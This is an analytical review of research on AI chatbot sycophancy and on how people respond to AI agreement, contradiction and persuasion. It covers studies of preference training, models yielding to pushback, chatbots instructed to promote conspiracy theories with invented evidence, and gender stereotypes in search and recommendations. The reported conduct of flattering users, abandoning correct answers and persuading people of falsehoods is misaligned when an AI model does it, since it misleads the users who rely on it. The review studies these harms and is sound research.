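Suppose people choose the more accurate of two otherwise equal replies 55% of the time, because errors are hard to spot, and the more agreeable one 60% of the time. On a log-odds scale, accuracy then adds ln(0.55/0.45) ≈ 0.20 to a reply's score, and agreement adds ln(0.60/0.40) ≈ 0.41. If the two effects are additive, a false reply that agrees with the user scores about 0.2 higher than a true one that disagrees. Training on these choices will push the chatbot towards the false reply, even though nobody asked for it.

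According to Cheng (2025), people rated sycophantic replies as higher in quality, and *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024) cites research that traces sycophancy to preference data and to training on it. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, adds evidence from four families of open models whose developers published versions from different stages of training. In all four, training after the initial learning from text made the model more likely to agree with a user's stated choice. In one family, stating a choice raised agreement by 19 points before the stage that used pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and by 42 points after it. Since the effect was already 19 points before that stage, preference training can't be the only cause.

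### How often current models give in

Parikh's main experiment covered 106 models, including many from 2026, and 20 everyday decisions such as what to name a cat or which job to take. The models could answer only yes or no. On average, they said yes to a neutral question ("Is Luna the better choice?") 48% of the time. When the user first wrote "I've settled on Luna", average agreement rose by 24 points to 72%, and it rose in 105 of the 106 models. Parikh asked about both options in each pair. At that rate, the average model would tell two users with opposite choices that they were both right at least 44% of the time (72 + 72 − 100).

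Many newer models agree less when the user writes "Luna is the better choice, right?" than when the user asks neutrally. The drop is 32 points for Claude Fable 5 and 28 points for GPT-6.1 Sol. It may not reflect a general resistance to leading questions, because models that resist "right?" still tend to agree when the user simply states the choice, and almost all models agree more with "maybe?" than with "right?". Parikh suggests that training may have targeted phrases like "right?", though the experiment can't establish that.

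*Ask Don't Tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026) found more sycophancy in response to statements than to questions, and more when the user sounded more certain. The finding on certainty is hard to reconcile with Parikh's "maybe?" result, but both studies still favour leaving the opinion out. *Ask Don't Tell* also found that turning a statement into a question worked more reliably than telling the model not to be sycophantic.

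None of Parikh's decisions had a correct answer, so agreeing with the user may be harmless. On factual questions, how often models give in to the user depends heavily on the subject. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Address Common Vaccination Myths and Misconceptions* tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 on eleven vaccine myths, and all three rejected every myth, even when the user posed as a convinced believer. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026) covered 500 medical questions and found that models gave in on 16.6% of those about epidemiology and risk factors, but on only 1.8% to 5.5% in other categories. Sycophancy varied more between questions than between models. Well-known myths are probably the easiest for models to reject, because the training text contains so many rebuttals.

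Pushing back on a correct answer can also make a model drop it. *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist* (Illingworth, 2026) describes a November 2026 report by UNESCO and University College London in which all 15 models abandoned a significant share of their correct answers about climate, mostly at the first objection. The report did not give results for each model. Illingworth tried similar pressure in 27 conversations with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and only one of the three gave way.

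Willison quotes figures from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, on real conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance. An automatic classifier detected sycophancy in 9% of them, with higher rates for relationships (25%) and spirituality (38%). Users often have strong views on these two subjects, and there may be no agreed answer.

Users can influence the answer without putting an opinion in the question. In a test that The Nerve describes, Grok and ChatGPT answered climate questions very differently depending on whether users introduced themselves as trusting scientists or as sceptical of vaccines. MetaAI gave both users much the same information, according to the AI Incident Database.

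### The model's share of the blame

When a model affirms a false claim that the user supplied, the model is only part of the problem. *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment that helps separate the model's part from the user's. Rodriguez and colleagues at the University of Arizona wrote 100 false statements, from "Cheese is green" to more obscure ones, and repeated each one 50 times in a single conversation with each of seven models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet affirmed the statement least often, in 0.08% of responses, and ChatGPT 3.5 most often, in 12.3%. Gemini 1.5 Pro did so in 3.1%, and the other four in less than 1.5%. All seven models are now old.

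Few people repeat themselves 50 times, so the first reply is closer to ordinary use. ChatGPT 3.5 affirmed 3 of the 100 statements at first and 18 by the last repetition. Argument could work better than repetition. ScholarPeer's *Repeated Falsehoods Can Make AI Models Change Their Minds* (2026) gives a rate of 22.2% for DeepSeek-R1 under increasingly forceful prompts, although the model's sarcastic replies were hard to classify.

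When the user only repeated the false statement, even the worst model, ChatGPT 3.5, rejected it in about 87% of its responses. A user who still believed it after such a reply could hardly blame the model. Let a be the rate at which the model affirms a false belief, and k the share of users who keep the belief after the model rejects it. If everyone who hears agreement keeps the belief, the model's agreement accounts for this share of the false beliefs that survive:

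a / [a + (1 − a) × k]

With the rates from the repetition experiment and k at 50%, the share is about 22% for the worst model and 0.2% for the best. With k at 10%, it is 58% and 0.8%. So we can't tell from a low rate of sycophancy alone how much of the blame belongs to the user, because that also depends on how people react when a chatbot contradicts them. The rates may also underestimate sycophancy in everyday use, since most of the statements reversed widely known facts, while the false beliefs people bring to a chatbot are usually more plausible.

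### One question in three wordings

Users can check for an echo themselves by asking the same thing in different ways. Take the autocomplete suggestion about men and their feelings:

| Wording | Question |
|---|---|
| Leading | Why do men suppress their feelings more than women do? |
| Neutral | Do men and women differ in how much they suppress their feelings, and if so, by how much? |
| Reversed | Why do women suppress their feelings more than men do? |

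Each question needs a new conversation, preferably with the chatbot's memory off, because earlier messages and stored details about the user can affect the reply. If the chatbot answers the leading question by explaining why men do it more, and the reversed question by explaining why women do it more, it is following the prompt. It would have agreed with the user whether or not the claim was true, so its agreement is almost no evidence for the claim. If it accepts the leading question but corrects the reversed one, and the neutral answer points the same way, something other than the wording is influencing the answer. It might also correct both and report little difference.

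The leading and reversed questions are the most useful to compare, because they differ only in which sex comes first. The phrasing of a neutral question can also affect the answer. In Parikh's experiment, the average rate of yes answers to three neutral questions about the same choices ranged from 31% to 71%. Replies also vary by chance, so it is worth repeating the questions before reading much into a single contradiction. It also helps to ask how large the difference is, because a vague reply, such as that men hide sadness and women hide anger, can seem to fit the leading, reversed and neutral questions.

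The same method works with a search engine. The user searches for the claim, its reverse and a neutral phrase such as "sex differences in emotional suppression", then checks whether the results support different conclusions depending on the wording. The method can't detect an error that appears in every answer. A stereotype that is common in a chatbot's training text could bias all three replies in the same way, and the user would then need a study that measured the difference.

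## Judging an answer that agrees or disagrees

In a 2026 experiment at the University of Michigan, 482 US adults gave their views on three interpersonal dilemmas, and a chatbot either agreed or disagreed with them. Agreement made people more confident, but disagreement did not significantly lower their confidence. People also saw the chatbot that disagreed as more machine-like, which may have made it easier to dismiss.

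The dilemmas had no right answer, so the experiment shows that people respond differently to agreement and disagreement, but not that they reach wrong conclusions. Medical diagnoses come closer to a test of error because a diagnosis can be wrong and harm a patient.

### Advice about a diagnosis

In *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, Bashkirova and Krpan (2024) studied mental-health professionals and psychology students who knew how to assess patients and decide what care they need. The participants made a preliminary diagnosis from a written case, then saw a recommendation from a mock AI system. They trusted the recommendation more, and accepted it more often, when it matched their diagnosis. Participants who claimed more expertise were more sceptical of recommendations that didn't match.

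The acceptance result is partly automatic, since a person who accepts a matching recommendation is just keeping their own diagnosis. The trust result is more informative, but a clinician whose diagnoses are usually right has good reason to doubt a system that disagrees. Whether these participants had that reason depends on how accurate they were, and claimed expertise is a poor guide to accuracy. Such scepticism could help clinicians catch a faulty recommendation, but it could also lead them to reject one that corrected their own bias.

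Röthlingshöfer and colleagues gave 81 people, most of them under 35, eight short descriptions of symptoms in everyday language. For each description, participants chose one of three diagnoses and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. They then heard a voice recommend a diagnosis and explain it in two or three sentences, after which they chose and rated their confidence again. The researchers had scripted the advice to confirm each person's choice in four cases and contradict it in the other four.

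| | AI confirmed the choice | AI contradicted the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Participants changed their diagnosis | 1.2% of cases | 45.7% of cases |
| Average confidence before the advice | 4.46 | 4.42 |
| Average confidence after the advice | 5.42 | 4.34 |
| Average time taken over the final choice | 2.7 seconds | 6.0 seconds |

These people took contradiction into account, changing their diagnosis almost half the time. Their average confidence barely changed because it fell in some cases and rose in others. In the 176 cases where they kept their diagnosis, their confidence fell by 0.36 points. In the 148 where they switched, they were 0.24 points more confident in the new diagnosis than they had been in the old one.

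Half the advice came in a human-like voice and half in a flat, machine-like one, but the voice had no detectable effect on any of these results. So a machine-like manner may not be enough to make people dismiss advice. Perhaps the Michigan participants first disliked being contradicted and then thought of the chatbot as a machine.

Röthlingshöfer and colleagues read the lopsided confidence ratings as a sign of confirmation bias. They argue that an even-handed person would lose about as much confidence after contradiction as they gain after confirmation. But this isn't true when people have three options and can switch. Suppose someone is 60% sure of diagnosis A and gives B and C 20% each. The AI is right 75% of the time and divides its errors evenly between the two wrong answers. By Bayes' rule:

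- if the AI says A, belief in A should rise to 0.6 × 0.75 / (0.6 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.125 + 0.2 × 0.125) = 90%
- if the AI says B, belief in A should fall to 30% and belief in B should rise to 60%

Belief in A rises or falls by 30 points, depending on whether the AI confirms or contradicts it. But after the AI says B, this person should switch to B and be 60% sure of it, as sure as they were of A. Their reported confidence would therefore rise by 30 points after confirmation and not change after contradiction, even though they are unbiased.

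The people who kept their diagnosis are a fairer test. If someone in the same position thinks the AI is right only half the time, confirmation should raise their confidence from 60% to 75%, and contradiction should lower it to 50% without making them switch. The loss should therefore be two-thirds of the gain. In the experiment it was a little over a third (0.36 against 0.96), which does look like bias. However, these people were probably more confident in themselves or less trusting of the AI than average, and either would make the loss smaller. The longer decision times after contradiction are also ambiguous, because people could have spent the extra time picking a new answer or looking for faults in the advice.

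The researchers also did not score any diagnosis as correct. They wrote their cases from an artificially generated dataset, and no clinician checked the cases. As an example of an actual error, they cite an experiment by Rosbach and colleagues in which pathologists estimated the percentage of tumour in tissue samples. When the AI repeated a pathologist's mistaken estimate, it reinforced the mistake, which Rosbach and colleagues call false confirmation. Unexpectedly, time pressure weakened the effect. This is more direct evidence of harm than any rise in confidence about a dilemma, because the second opinion reinforced an error it should have corrected.

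### Chatbots that take the user's side

A sycophantic chatbot agrees with the user throughout a conversation, whereas a scripted recommendation agrees or disagrees only once. Several experiments have compared people who talk to a sycophantic chatbot with people who talk to something less agreeable.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, ran two experiments on personal conflicts. In the first, 804 people imagined themselves in one of four situations from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's users had judged that the person was in the wrong, while OpenAI's GPT-4o had said the opposite. Participants read either GPT-4o's reply or a reply in the same style that agreed with the forum's users. In the second, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives over eight rounds with a version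 of GPT-4o that the researchers had instructed to treat the person's actions as either justified or unjustified.

| Difference between the agreeing and disagreeing AI | One reply about an imagined conflict | Eight rounds about the person's own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| How right people thought they were (1–7) | +2.04 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends (1–7) | −1.45 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the replies | 9% higher | 9% higher |
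| Likelihood of using the AI again | 13% higher | 13% higher |

Neither experiment had a neutral chatbot. The critical one in the live conversations had instructions to treat the user's behaviour as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", which is harsher than most advisers would be. The gap of 1.04 points therefore combines any increase from agreement with any decrease from criticism. The Michigan result suggests that agreement accounted for most of the gap, but Cheng and colleagues' data can't confirm that. The first experiment has an advantage over the Michigan dilemmas because it included an outside verdict, though only the opinion of a Reddit forum. People who read the agreeing reply moved away from that verdict.

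Participants often described the sycophantic chatbot as objective, fair or unbiased, and did so about as often as people who had talked to the critical chatbot. Flattery neither raised nor lowered how objective the chatbot seemed, although people should consider an adviser who takes their side on everything less objective. According to The Decoder, the later version of the study in *Science* found that telling participants the reply came from an AI did not change the effect.

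Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) provide the missing baseline, this time for politics, in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*. In the first of their three experiments, 1,083 Americans had a short discussion with GPT-4o. The researchers told the model to validate one group's views on gun control and to question another group's. A third group discussed gun control with the default GPT-4o, and a control group talked to it about cats and dogs.

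Iyer (2025), in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*, reports that the sycophantic chatbot made attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme than in the control group, while the disagreeable one made them 2.28 points less extreme. Certainty rose by 4.04 points with the sycophantic chatbot and fell with the disagreeable one. These shifts were small, but disagreement changed attitudes nearly as much as agreement did.

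Participants viewed the sycophantic chatbot as unbiased and the one that contradicted them as highly biased, although the researchers had instructed both to take a side. People treated unwelcome evidence about the death penalty in much the same way. So a person's complaint that a chatbot is biased doesn't reliably show whether it has influenced them.

GPT-4o without special instructions did not significantly increase the extremity of users' views, although Rathje and colleagues had expected it to. The harm in these experiments therefore comes from chatbots that the researchers made sycophantic, and we can't assume that ordinary chats about politics have the same effect. Cheng and colleagues partly address this limitation for personal advice by checking that their sycophantic model endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial models did in 2025.

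### Agreement by selected examples

A chatbot can also mislead without saying anything false, by choosing examples that suit the user's guess. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) tested this with a number task much like Wason's, in which participants tried to discover a rule. Some used an ordinary chatbot, some used one told to confirm their guesses, and others received random sequences that fitted the true rule, which was about even numbers. In the last group, 29.5% discovered the rule, nearly five times the rate among people with the ordinary chatbot. The ordinary chatbot had the same effect as the one told to confirm guesses.

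The paper's mathematical argument is that this would happen even to someone who reasons perfectly. Suppose a user thinks a narrow rule and a broad one are equally likely. The narrow rule allows 10 sequences, and the broad one allows those and 90 more. If the user assumes each example is drawn at random from the sequences the true rule allows, any sequence that fits the narrow rule is ten times as likely under that rule as under the broad one (1 in 10 against 1 in 100). One such example raises the user's belief in the narrow rule from 50% to 91%, and a second raises it to 99%.

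The arithmetic is right if the examples are random. If the chatbot picked them because they fit the narrow rule the user proposed, they would have looked the same under either rule, and the user's confidence should stay at 50%. Random sequences quickly expose the mistake, because nine in ten sequences that fit the broad rule break the narrow one. Even so, about 70% of the people who received unbiased examples did not find the rule, so sycophancy is far from the only obstacle.

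### Conversations that change people's minds

Research on conspiracy theories provides the strongest evidence that people don't simply dismiss a machine that contradicts them. In 2024 a team led by the psychologist Thomas Costello reported that people who believed a conspiracy theory believed it less after a chatbot had argued against it. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found that these conversations reduce belief even when people think the AI is a human. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, concluded that chatbots reduce belief despite people seeing them as AI. Both results count against automation bias as the explanation, because people who were merely deferring to a machine should stop when they think they are talking to a person.

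Results are similar in politics. Hruschka and Appel (2026) had 1,035 US adults chat with an AI that disagreed with them. According to Tech and Social Cohesion's *Designed to Agree*, the conversations were about the participants' deeply held positions. Participants became less polarised, and those whose chatbot listened actively also became more willing to talk to people with opposing opinions.

These studies leave open whether people were responding to the truth or just to whatever the chatbot argued. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested this with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated how likely it was to be true, from 0 to 100. They then talked to a model that argued for or against it, and rated the theory again. A fact check classed 91% of the theories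 as false and 2% as true.

The first three experiments used versions of GPT-4o:

| Version of GPT-4o | Participants | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 1,092 | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard | 814 | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard, told to use only accurate arguments | 818 | +4.6 | −11.0 |

In the first two experiments, the model moved people about as far towards a mostly false claim as away from it. In signal detection terms, their average response showed almost no sensitivity. In the fourth experiment, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief by 16 to 23 points and lowered it by 17 to 25. GPT-5.2 mostly ignored the instruction to mislead and usually argued against the theory instead. Belief fell by 14 points among the people it was supposed to convince.

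Some results are more encouraging. In the first experiment, 16% of people changed their belief by 40 points or more when the model argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued in favour. False beliefs were also easily corrected. After a model had argued for a theory, a second conversation corrected its false claims, and people ended up believing the theory 5.8 points less than they had at the start. But the correction came straight away, and participants also learned that the first chatbot had misled them. One participant who was 49% sure that the government spreads chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour went to 99% after the first conversation and 10% after the second. This person ended with a sensible view, but seems to have adopted the position of whichever chatbot they had used most recently.

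People were more careful about what they would say in public. In the fourth experiment, they wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation and said how likely they would be to share it. When the model argued against the theory, the share of people who would post in support of it fell by 23.9 percentage points. When a model argued in favour, that share rose by at most 8.8 points, and none of the increases was statistically significant. Perhaps people whose belief had risen from 50% to 65% were still too unsure to post about it.

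### Which chatbot people trusted more

Costello and colleagues also report that people trusted AI more after a chatbot had argued for the conspiracy theory than after it had argued against it, but the difference was small. In their first experiment, trust in AI rose in both groups, by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale after arguments for the theory and by 0.37 after arguments against it. The difference between the groups was 0.09 standard deviations. It was the same size in the second experiment but not quite statistically significant.

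People's ratings of the conversation differed more clearly. In the first experiment, those who heard the case for the theory rated the arguments 4.11 out of 5, compared with 3.84 among those who heard the case against it. They also reported learning more new information (6.15 compared with 5.14 out of 10) and found the chatbot less adversarial. Costello and colleagues suggest that people had picked theories they found partly credible, so a chatbot that argued against those theories was also questioning their judgement. Invented evidence may also help explain why people reported learning more, since they could not have seen it before. With the safeguards removed, more than a quarter of the model's relevant claims for the theories were false.

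The two chatbots got almost identical ratings for bias, whereas people in Rathje and colleagues' experiments saw the disagreeable chatbot as much more biased. The difference makes sense if people accuse a source of bias mainly when they have a position to defend, since someone who is unsure about a conspiracy theory has less to defend than someone with a settled opinion on gun control.

Costello and colleagues pooled all four experiments, kept only the conversations in which the model followed its instructions, and reported that people rated the chatbot arguing against the theory 0.23 standard deviations higher than the one arguing for it. This does not fit the paper's other results, and the abstract and discussion both state the reverse, so it may be a labelling error. Until someone resolves the discrepancy, the finding that people prefer the misleading chatbot deserves less weight than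 the finding that it can persuade them.

### When people resist and when they yield

Contradiction had quite different effects in these experiments, which also differed in several other ways:

| Experiment | Starting view | What the AI offered | Response to contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bashkirova and Krpan | The participant's own clinical judgement | One recommendation | Less trust and less acceptance |
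| Röthlingshöfer and colleagues | A lay guess, held with medium confidence | One recommendation with a brief explanation | 46% switched |
| Rathje and colleagues | A political attitude | A short conversation | Slightly less extreme views, and complaints of bias |
| Costello and colleagues (standard GPT-4o) | Uncertainty about a conspiracy theory | A conversation with about 13 checkable claims | Belief fell by 13 points out of 100 |

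The most important difference is probably how much evidence the answer gives. Rathje and colleagues varied this in their third experiment, which involved 1,183 people and three models (Hedrih, 2026, *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*). Some of the sycophantic and disagreeable chatbots gave one-sided facts about the topic, and others only validated or disagreed. With facts, people who talked to the sycophantic chatbot ended up with more extreme attitudes than those who talked to the disagreeable one, but without facts there was no difference. Validation did make the conversation more enjoyable.

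An argument can mislead even when its facts are true. When Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, the share of false claims in its case for conspiracy theories fell from 22.8% to 5.9%. It also failed to argue for the theory in about 15% of conversations, often because it ended up arguing the opposite as it set out the facts. When it did argue for the theory, its arguments still had 64% of their earlier effect. It could pick true details that sounded suspicious and leave out the context. Checking each claim would not have protected a participant from this selective use of facts.

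The length of the exchange matters less than one might expect. A few spoken sentences led people to change almost half of their contradicted diagnoses. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, a single reply produced a larger gap than eight rounds of conversation, but the reply was about someone else's conflict, while the conversation was about the participants' own, which they presumably knew more about.

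*From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which an AI tried to change participants' minds while either posing as a human or presenting itself as an AI. People who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less, apparently because they assumed they could not change its mind. This made them easier to persuade, since people who argue come up with more reasons for their own side. The AI's advantage over the supposed human disappeared when participants received a message they could not answer, and shrank when the researchers told them that the AI was open to persuasion.

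Edwards and Smith found nearly the opposite, that readers worked hard to refute arguments they disliked. Arguing less isn't obviously an improvement, because a person who stops arguing also stops looking for faults and is then as open to a bad argument as to a good one. Tomaino's results are also hard to reconcile with those of Ballot and colleagues, who treat being seen as an AI as a disadvantage. The subject may explain the difference, since people may want a human source for health advice even if they argue less with a machine.

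It is less clear whether people hold on to opinions more firmly than to factual beliefs. In the Michigan dilemmas, a chatbot that disagreed could offer another opinion but no decisive fact, which may be why it did not significantly lower people's confidence. But people's political opinions did change in the experiments by Rathje and colleagues and by Hruschka and Appel. An opinion on gun control rests partly on beliefs about what gun laws do, which a chatbot can supply facts about. Any difference in how firmly people hold opinions and factual beliefs may therefore depend on how much evidence there is to offer.

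A strong prior belief makes people more resistant when the AI says little. The clinicians and students who claimed the most expertise were the most sceptical of a recommendation that contradicted them. IÉSEG's *Are we more likely to believe AI when it is wrong?* describes three experiments in which people tended to dismiss contradictory AI suggestions as long as events matched their expectations, often because they assumed the AI was malfunctioning. They responded differently after something unexpected happened. Dolan (2026), in *People trust human nurses more than AI*, reports that whether health advice fit people's intuitions often mattered more than whether it came from a nurse or an AI. But the believers in the 2024 conspiracy study also had strong priors, and they shifted their views when a chatbot gave them a sustained argument. It seems that people with firm beliefs can be persuaded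 but need more evidence.

This ranking is tentative because no experiment varied all four factors at once. Costello and colleagues' participants were unsure of their theory, heard a lot of evidence and had a real conversation, so each of these may have contributed to their change in belief. In those experiments, people who initially trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction, while political identification made no reliable difference.

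## Statements and pictures about women and men

The most direct test so far of how people judge algorithmic statements about gender included the autocomplete suggestion "men suppress their feelings". Such statements are harder to score than conspiracy theories because a generalisation about women or men can be biased and still partly true.

### Biased statements with an AI label

Serrano and colleagues had 122 Spanish speakers rate statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) and timed each answer. Two of their four groups completed two questionnaires, five days apart. Each questionnaire contained 20 biased statements from Google's autocomplete, such as "men need to have sexual relations", and 20 factual ones written by people, such as "women tend to hold fewer positions of power". One questionnaire gave no information about sources. In the other, the researchers told participants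 that AI had generated some of the statements, but not which ones.

| | No label | AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Biased statements: median agreement | 3 | 3 |
| Biased statements: median time to answer | 2.93 seconds | 2.97 seconds |
| Factual statements: median agreement | 4 | 5 |
| Factual statements: median time to answer | 2.91 seconds | 3.22 seconds |

The label did not significantly change how much participants agreed with the biased statements or how long they spent on them. Participants told the two kinds of statement apart, and the gap between 3 and 4 was the largest effect in the experiment. The rise from 4 to 5 was not statistically significant, but the 309-millisecond slowdown on factual statements was.

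The data give little support to Serrano and colleagues' suggestion that people may scrutinise AI-generated content less than human-written content. If the label had reduced scrutiny, people should have answered the biased statements faster or agreed with them more, and they did neither. The best evidence for the suggestion is that, with the label, people spent about a quarter of a second less on biased statements than on factual ones, but this gap appeared because they slowed down on the factual ones. They also did not know which statements came from AI, so they could not have chosen to check those less unless they recognised them by their style. The slowing looks more like extra caution, although the factual statements needed it least. Serrano and colleagues also consider the possibility that participants somewhat distrusted AI.

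The label may not even have caused the slowing. The two questionnaires contained different statements, and the label always appeared on the same questionnaire. If the factual statements in that questionnaire were slightly longer, people would have taken longer over them even without the label. The slowing was also significant only in the group that saw the labelled questionnaire second.

The same flaw weakens the null result, since easier wording could have hidden an effect of the label. The sample was also small. With 58 people answering both questionnaires, the experiment had roughly an 80% chance of detecting an effect of r = 0.37, medium-sized on the paper's scale, and less chance of detecting a smaller one. To show that a label makes no practical difference, researchers need an equivalence test, in which they decide beforehand how large a difference would matter, then check whether the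 data rule out a difference of that size.

The researchers did not ask participants what they believed beforehand, which is the main gap in the evidence on confirmation bias. A median of 3 could mean that most people were undecided about the biased statements, or that some agreed and others disagreed, each in line with their own beliefs. The researchers found no consistent difference between the sexes, but a sample of 89 men and only 32 women provides little evidence on this question. They also did not measure digital skills, so we don't know whether the people who doubted the biased statements were better at judging online information. Testing for automation bias would require a group that saw the statements attributed to a human, which the study lacked.

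The difference between 3 and 4 might also be partly due to wording. In the paper's examples, the factual statement is about what women "tend to" do, while the biased ones are unqualified claims about what men do or need. Some participants may have preferred the more careful claim.

### When agreeing is not a mistake

Someone who agrees that women hold fewer positions of power than men is accepting a true generalisation about gender. People are often right about such generalisations. Kay, Matuszek and Munson (2015), in *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations*, asked Americans what percentage of workers in various occupations were women. The true percentages accounted for 72% of the variation in the respondents' estimates.

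That figure shows that people knew which occupations have more women, but it doesn't rule out exaggeration. Someone who says 30% when the truth is 40%, and 10% when the truth is 30%, would still get a perfect score despite doubling each occupation's distance from an even split.

Other common associations are wrong. *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) examines age because, unlike intelligence or leadership, it has an agreed measure. The US census shows no systematic age difference between women and men in the workforce, yet women appeared younger than men across nearly 1.4 million online images and videos. Some of those images reflect real age differences in the group they show. Among celebrities on the film site IMDb, for example, women were 6.5 years younger on average. That gap may reflect who gets famous in film,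 but it is very weak evidence about the ages of women and men in other jobs, such as accounting.

Even when a difference is real, people can get its size wrong. According to Langston (2015), 27% of US chief executives were women at the time of Kay and colleagues' study, but women made up only 11% of the top 100 Google images for "CEO". A person who thinks that nine in ten chief executives are men is right that most are, but overestimates the gap.

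Fewer women than men study engineering, and people can easily but wrongly conclude from this that women are worse at it. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *User Acceptance of Gender Stereotypes in Automated Career Recommendations*, cite research in which men and women of the same measured ability chose different careers. So the difference in numbers is not by itself evidence that women are less able.

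The last common error is to apply a group average to an individual. Suppose men do suppress their feelings more than women, by half a standard deviation, and scores in both groups are normally distributed with the same spread. The probability that a randomly chosen man scores higher than a randomly chosen woman is then Φ(0.5/√2) ≈ 64%, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In more than a third of such pairs, the woman would suppress her feelings more. Kay and colleagues point out that an accurate stereotype can help when nothing more specific is known. But a person who knows even a little about how a particular man behaves usually has better evidence than the group average.

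A rating of 3 out of 5 may be the most sensible response to a claim as vague as "men suppress their feelings". To check the claim, a person first has to restate it as something data could contradict, for example that men score at least half a standard deviation higher than women on a particular test of emotional suppression.

### Career suggestions

Wang and colleagues studied advice instead of statements. They built a system that recommends college majors from a person's interests, using the Facebook likes and declared fields of study of 16,619 people. The gender-aware version learned only from people of the student's own gender. The debiased version represented each user's interests as a list of numbers, p, and removed the part related to gender:

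v = (average woman − average man) / length of that difference

p′ = p − (p · v)v

Here v is the direction that separates the average woman from the average man, and p · v is how far a user's interests lie in that direction. Subtracting that component leaves the user's other interests unchanged. The gender-aware version recommended computer science and mechanical engineering only to men, while the debiased version recommended computer science to men and women about equally often.

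The researchers then gave 202 students three recommendations each and asked whether they would consider each one. A yes scored 1, "I don't know" 0.5 and a no 0. The gender-aware system averaged 0.372 and the debiased one 0.279, a significant difference. Wang and colleagues conclude that removing bias from an algorithm may achieve little if its users are still biased.

The comparison is seriously flawed, though, because the debiased system also lacked a term that favours popular majors. With 1,380 possible fields, this may have led to more obscure suggestions, which students could have rejected for reasons unrelated to gender. A fair test would have kept the term in both systems or removed it from both.

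Another problem is that 82% of the students had already settled on a major and did not expect to change. Whether a student was still open to suggestions predicted acceptance better than anything else the researchers measured. A settled student might have accepted a suggestion only because it matched the major they were already taking, and a match is more likely if the system favours popular majors.

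Both systems were also very inaccurate. In a test on Facebook users, the debiased version scored 0.005 on a measure that gives 1 for ranking a person's actual field first and 0.5 for ranking it third, so it put the right field in its top three for at most 1% of people. The gender-aware version scored 0.0009. Students therefore preferred the less accurate system, but they had good reason to reject most suggestions from both.

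These flaws affect a second result less, because it concerns how students saw each major. Acceptance averaged 0.23 for majors they thought the other gender dominated, 0.364 for majors they thought their own gender dominated, and 0.342 when they didn't know. Students thus seem to have avoided majors they associated with the other gender more than they sought out ones they associated with their own. When asked directly, some students said they would not mind a field dominated by the other gender. Acceptance differed little among these students, and the pattern was clearest among the rest.

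A person can prefer to avoid a major and still hold accurate beliefs. A woman may turn down mechanical engineering because she expects discrimination there, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, while believing that women are as good at it as men. The experiment is therefore some evidence that people act more readily on gendered advice, but it does not show that they checked it less or believed anything false.

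### Choosing and rating search results

People also tend to prefer image search results that match a stereotype. Kay and colleagues made sets of eight images for each occupation, with different proportions of men and women. Participants picked one image to illustrate the occupation in a business presentation and rated how well the set matched the search term. They preferred images of the gender that dominated the occupation. They showed no overall preference for images of men or women, and male and female participants chose in much the same way.

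One possible reason is that the less typical pictures were worse. Kay and colleagues noticed that many images of female construction workers were sexualised caricatures, and other raters had judged pictures of the minority gender less professional and more inappropriate. But the preference remained after the researchers adjusted for such ratings. The preference may still not be a troubling bias, because someone who needs a single picture to represent an occupation has a reason to choose a typical one.

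The evidence for text is much weaker. In *Do Perceived Gender Biases in Retrieval Results Affect Relevance Judgements?*, Krieg, Parada-Cabaleiro and colleagues (2022) prepared male and female versions of the same documents for six search queries, such as "how to become ceo" and "how to easily clean at home". Fifty people rated each version's relevance from 0 to 3. Among the documents that were actually relevant, the version that fitted the stereotype scored higher for five of the six queries, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The largest was 0.34 points, for housework. If stereotypes had no effect, that version would still score higher for at least five of the six queries about 11% of the time.

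Documents that did not answer the query gave no support. Ratings for three of the six leaned towards the stereotype, but the only significant difference went against it, with people rating a document for the query "what is considered plus size" as more relevant in its male version. Krieg and colleagues say that six queries are too few for reliable conclusions.

### How skewed real search pictures are

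Pictures can also change what people believe, and how much this matters depends partly on how far ordinary search results depart from reality. For occupations, search images seem to exaggerate the share of men modestly. Kay and colleagues examined Google images for 45 occupations in 2013 and estimated that an occupation with equal numbers of women and men would have about 45% women in its pictures. *Online images amplify gender bias* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues, 2024) used images collected in 2020 for thousands of occupations and social roles. For the 685 occupations matched with official US figures, its scores correspond to an average of about 57.5% men in the images and 54% in reality.

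Image searches for parliaments show no such exaggeration on average. Rohrbach, Makhortykh and Sydorova (2026), in *The Prevalence and Consequences of Women’s Algorithmic Underrepresentation*, searched for images of 84 parliamentary chambers in 56 countries. Women made up 29% of the people pictured for lower chambers and 28% for upper ones, compared with a worldwide average of about 27% of members. The images showed significantly too few women for 20 chambers, including the US Senate (by 5.8 percentage points), and too many for 21 others.

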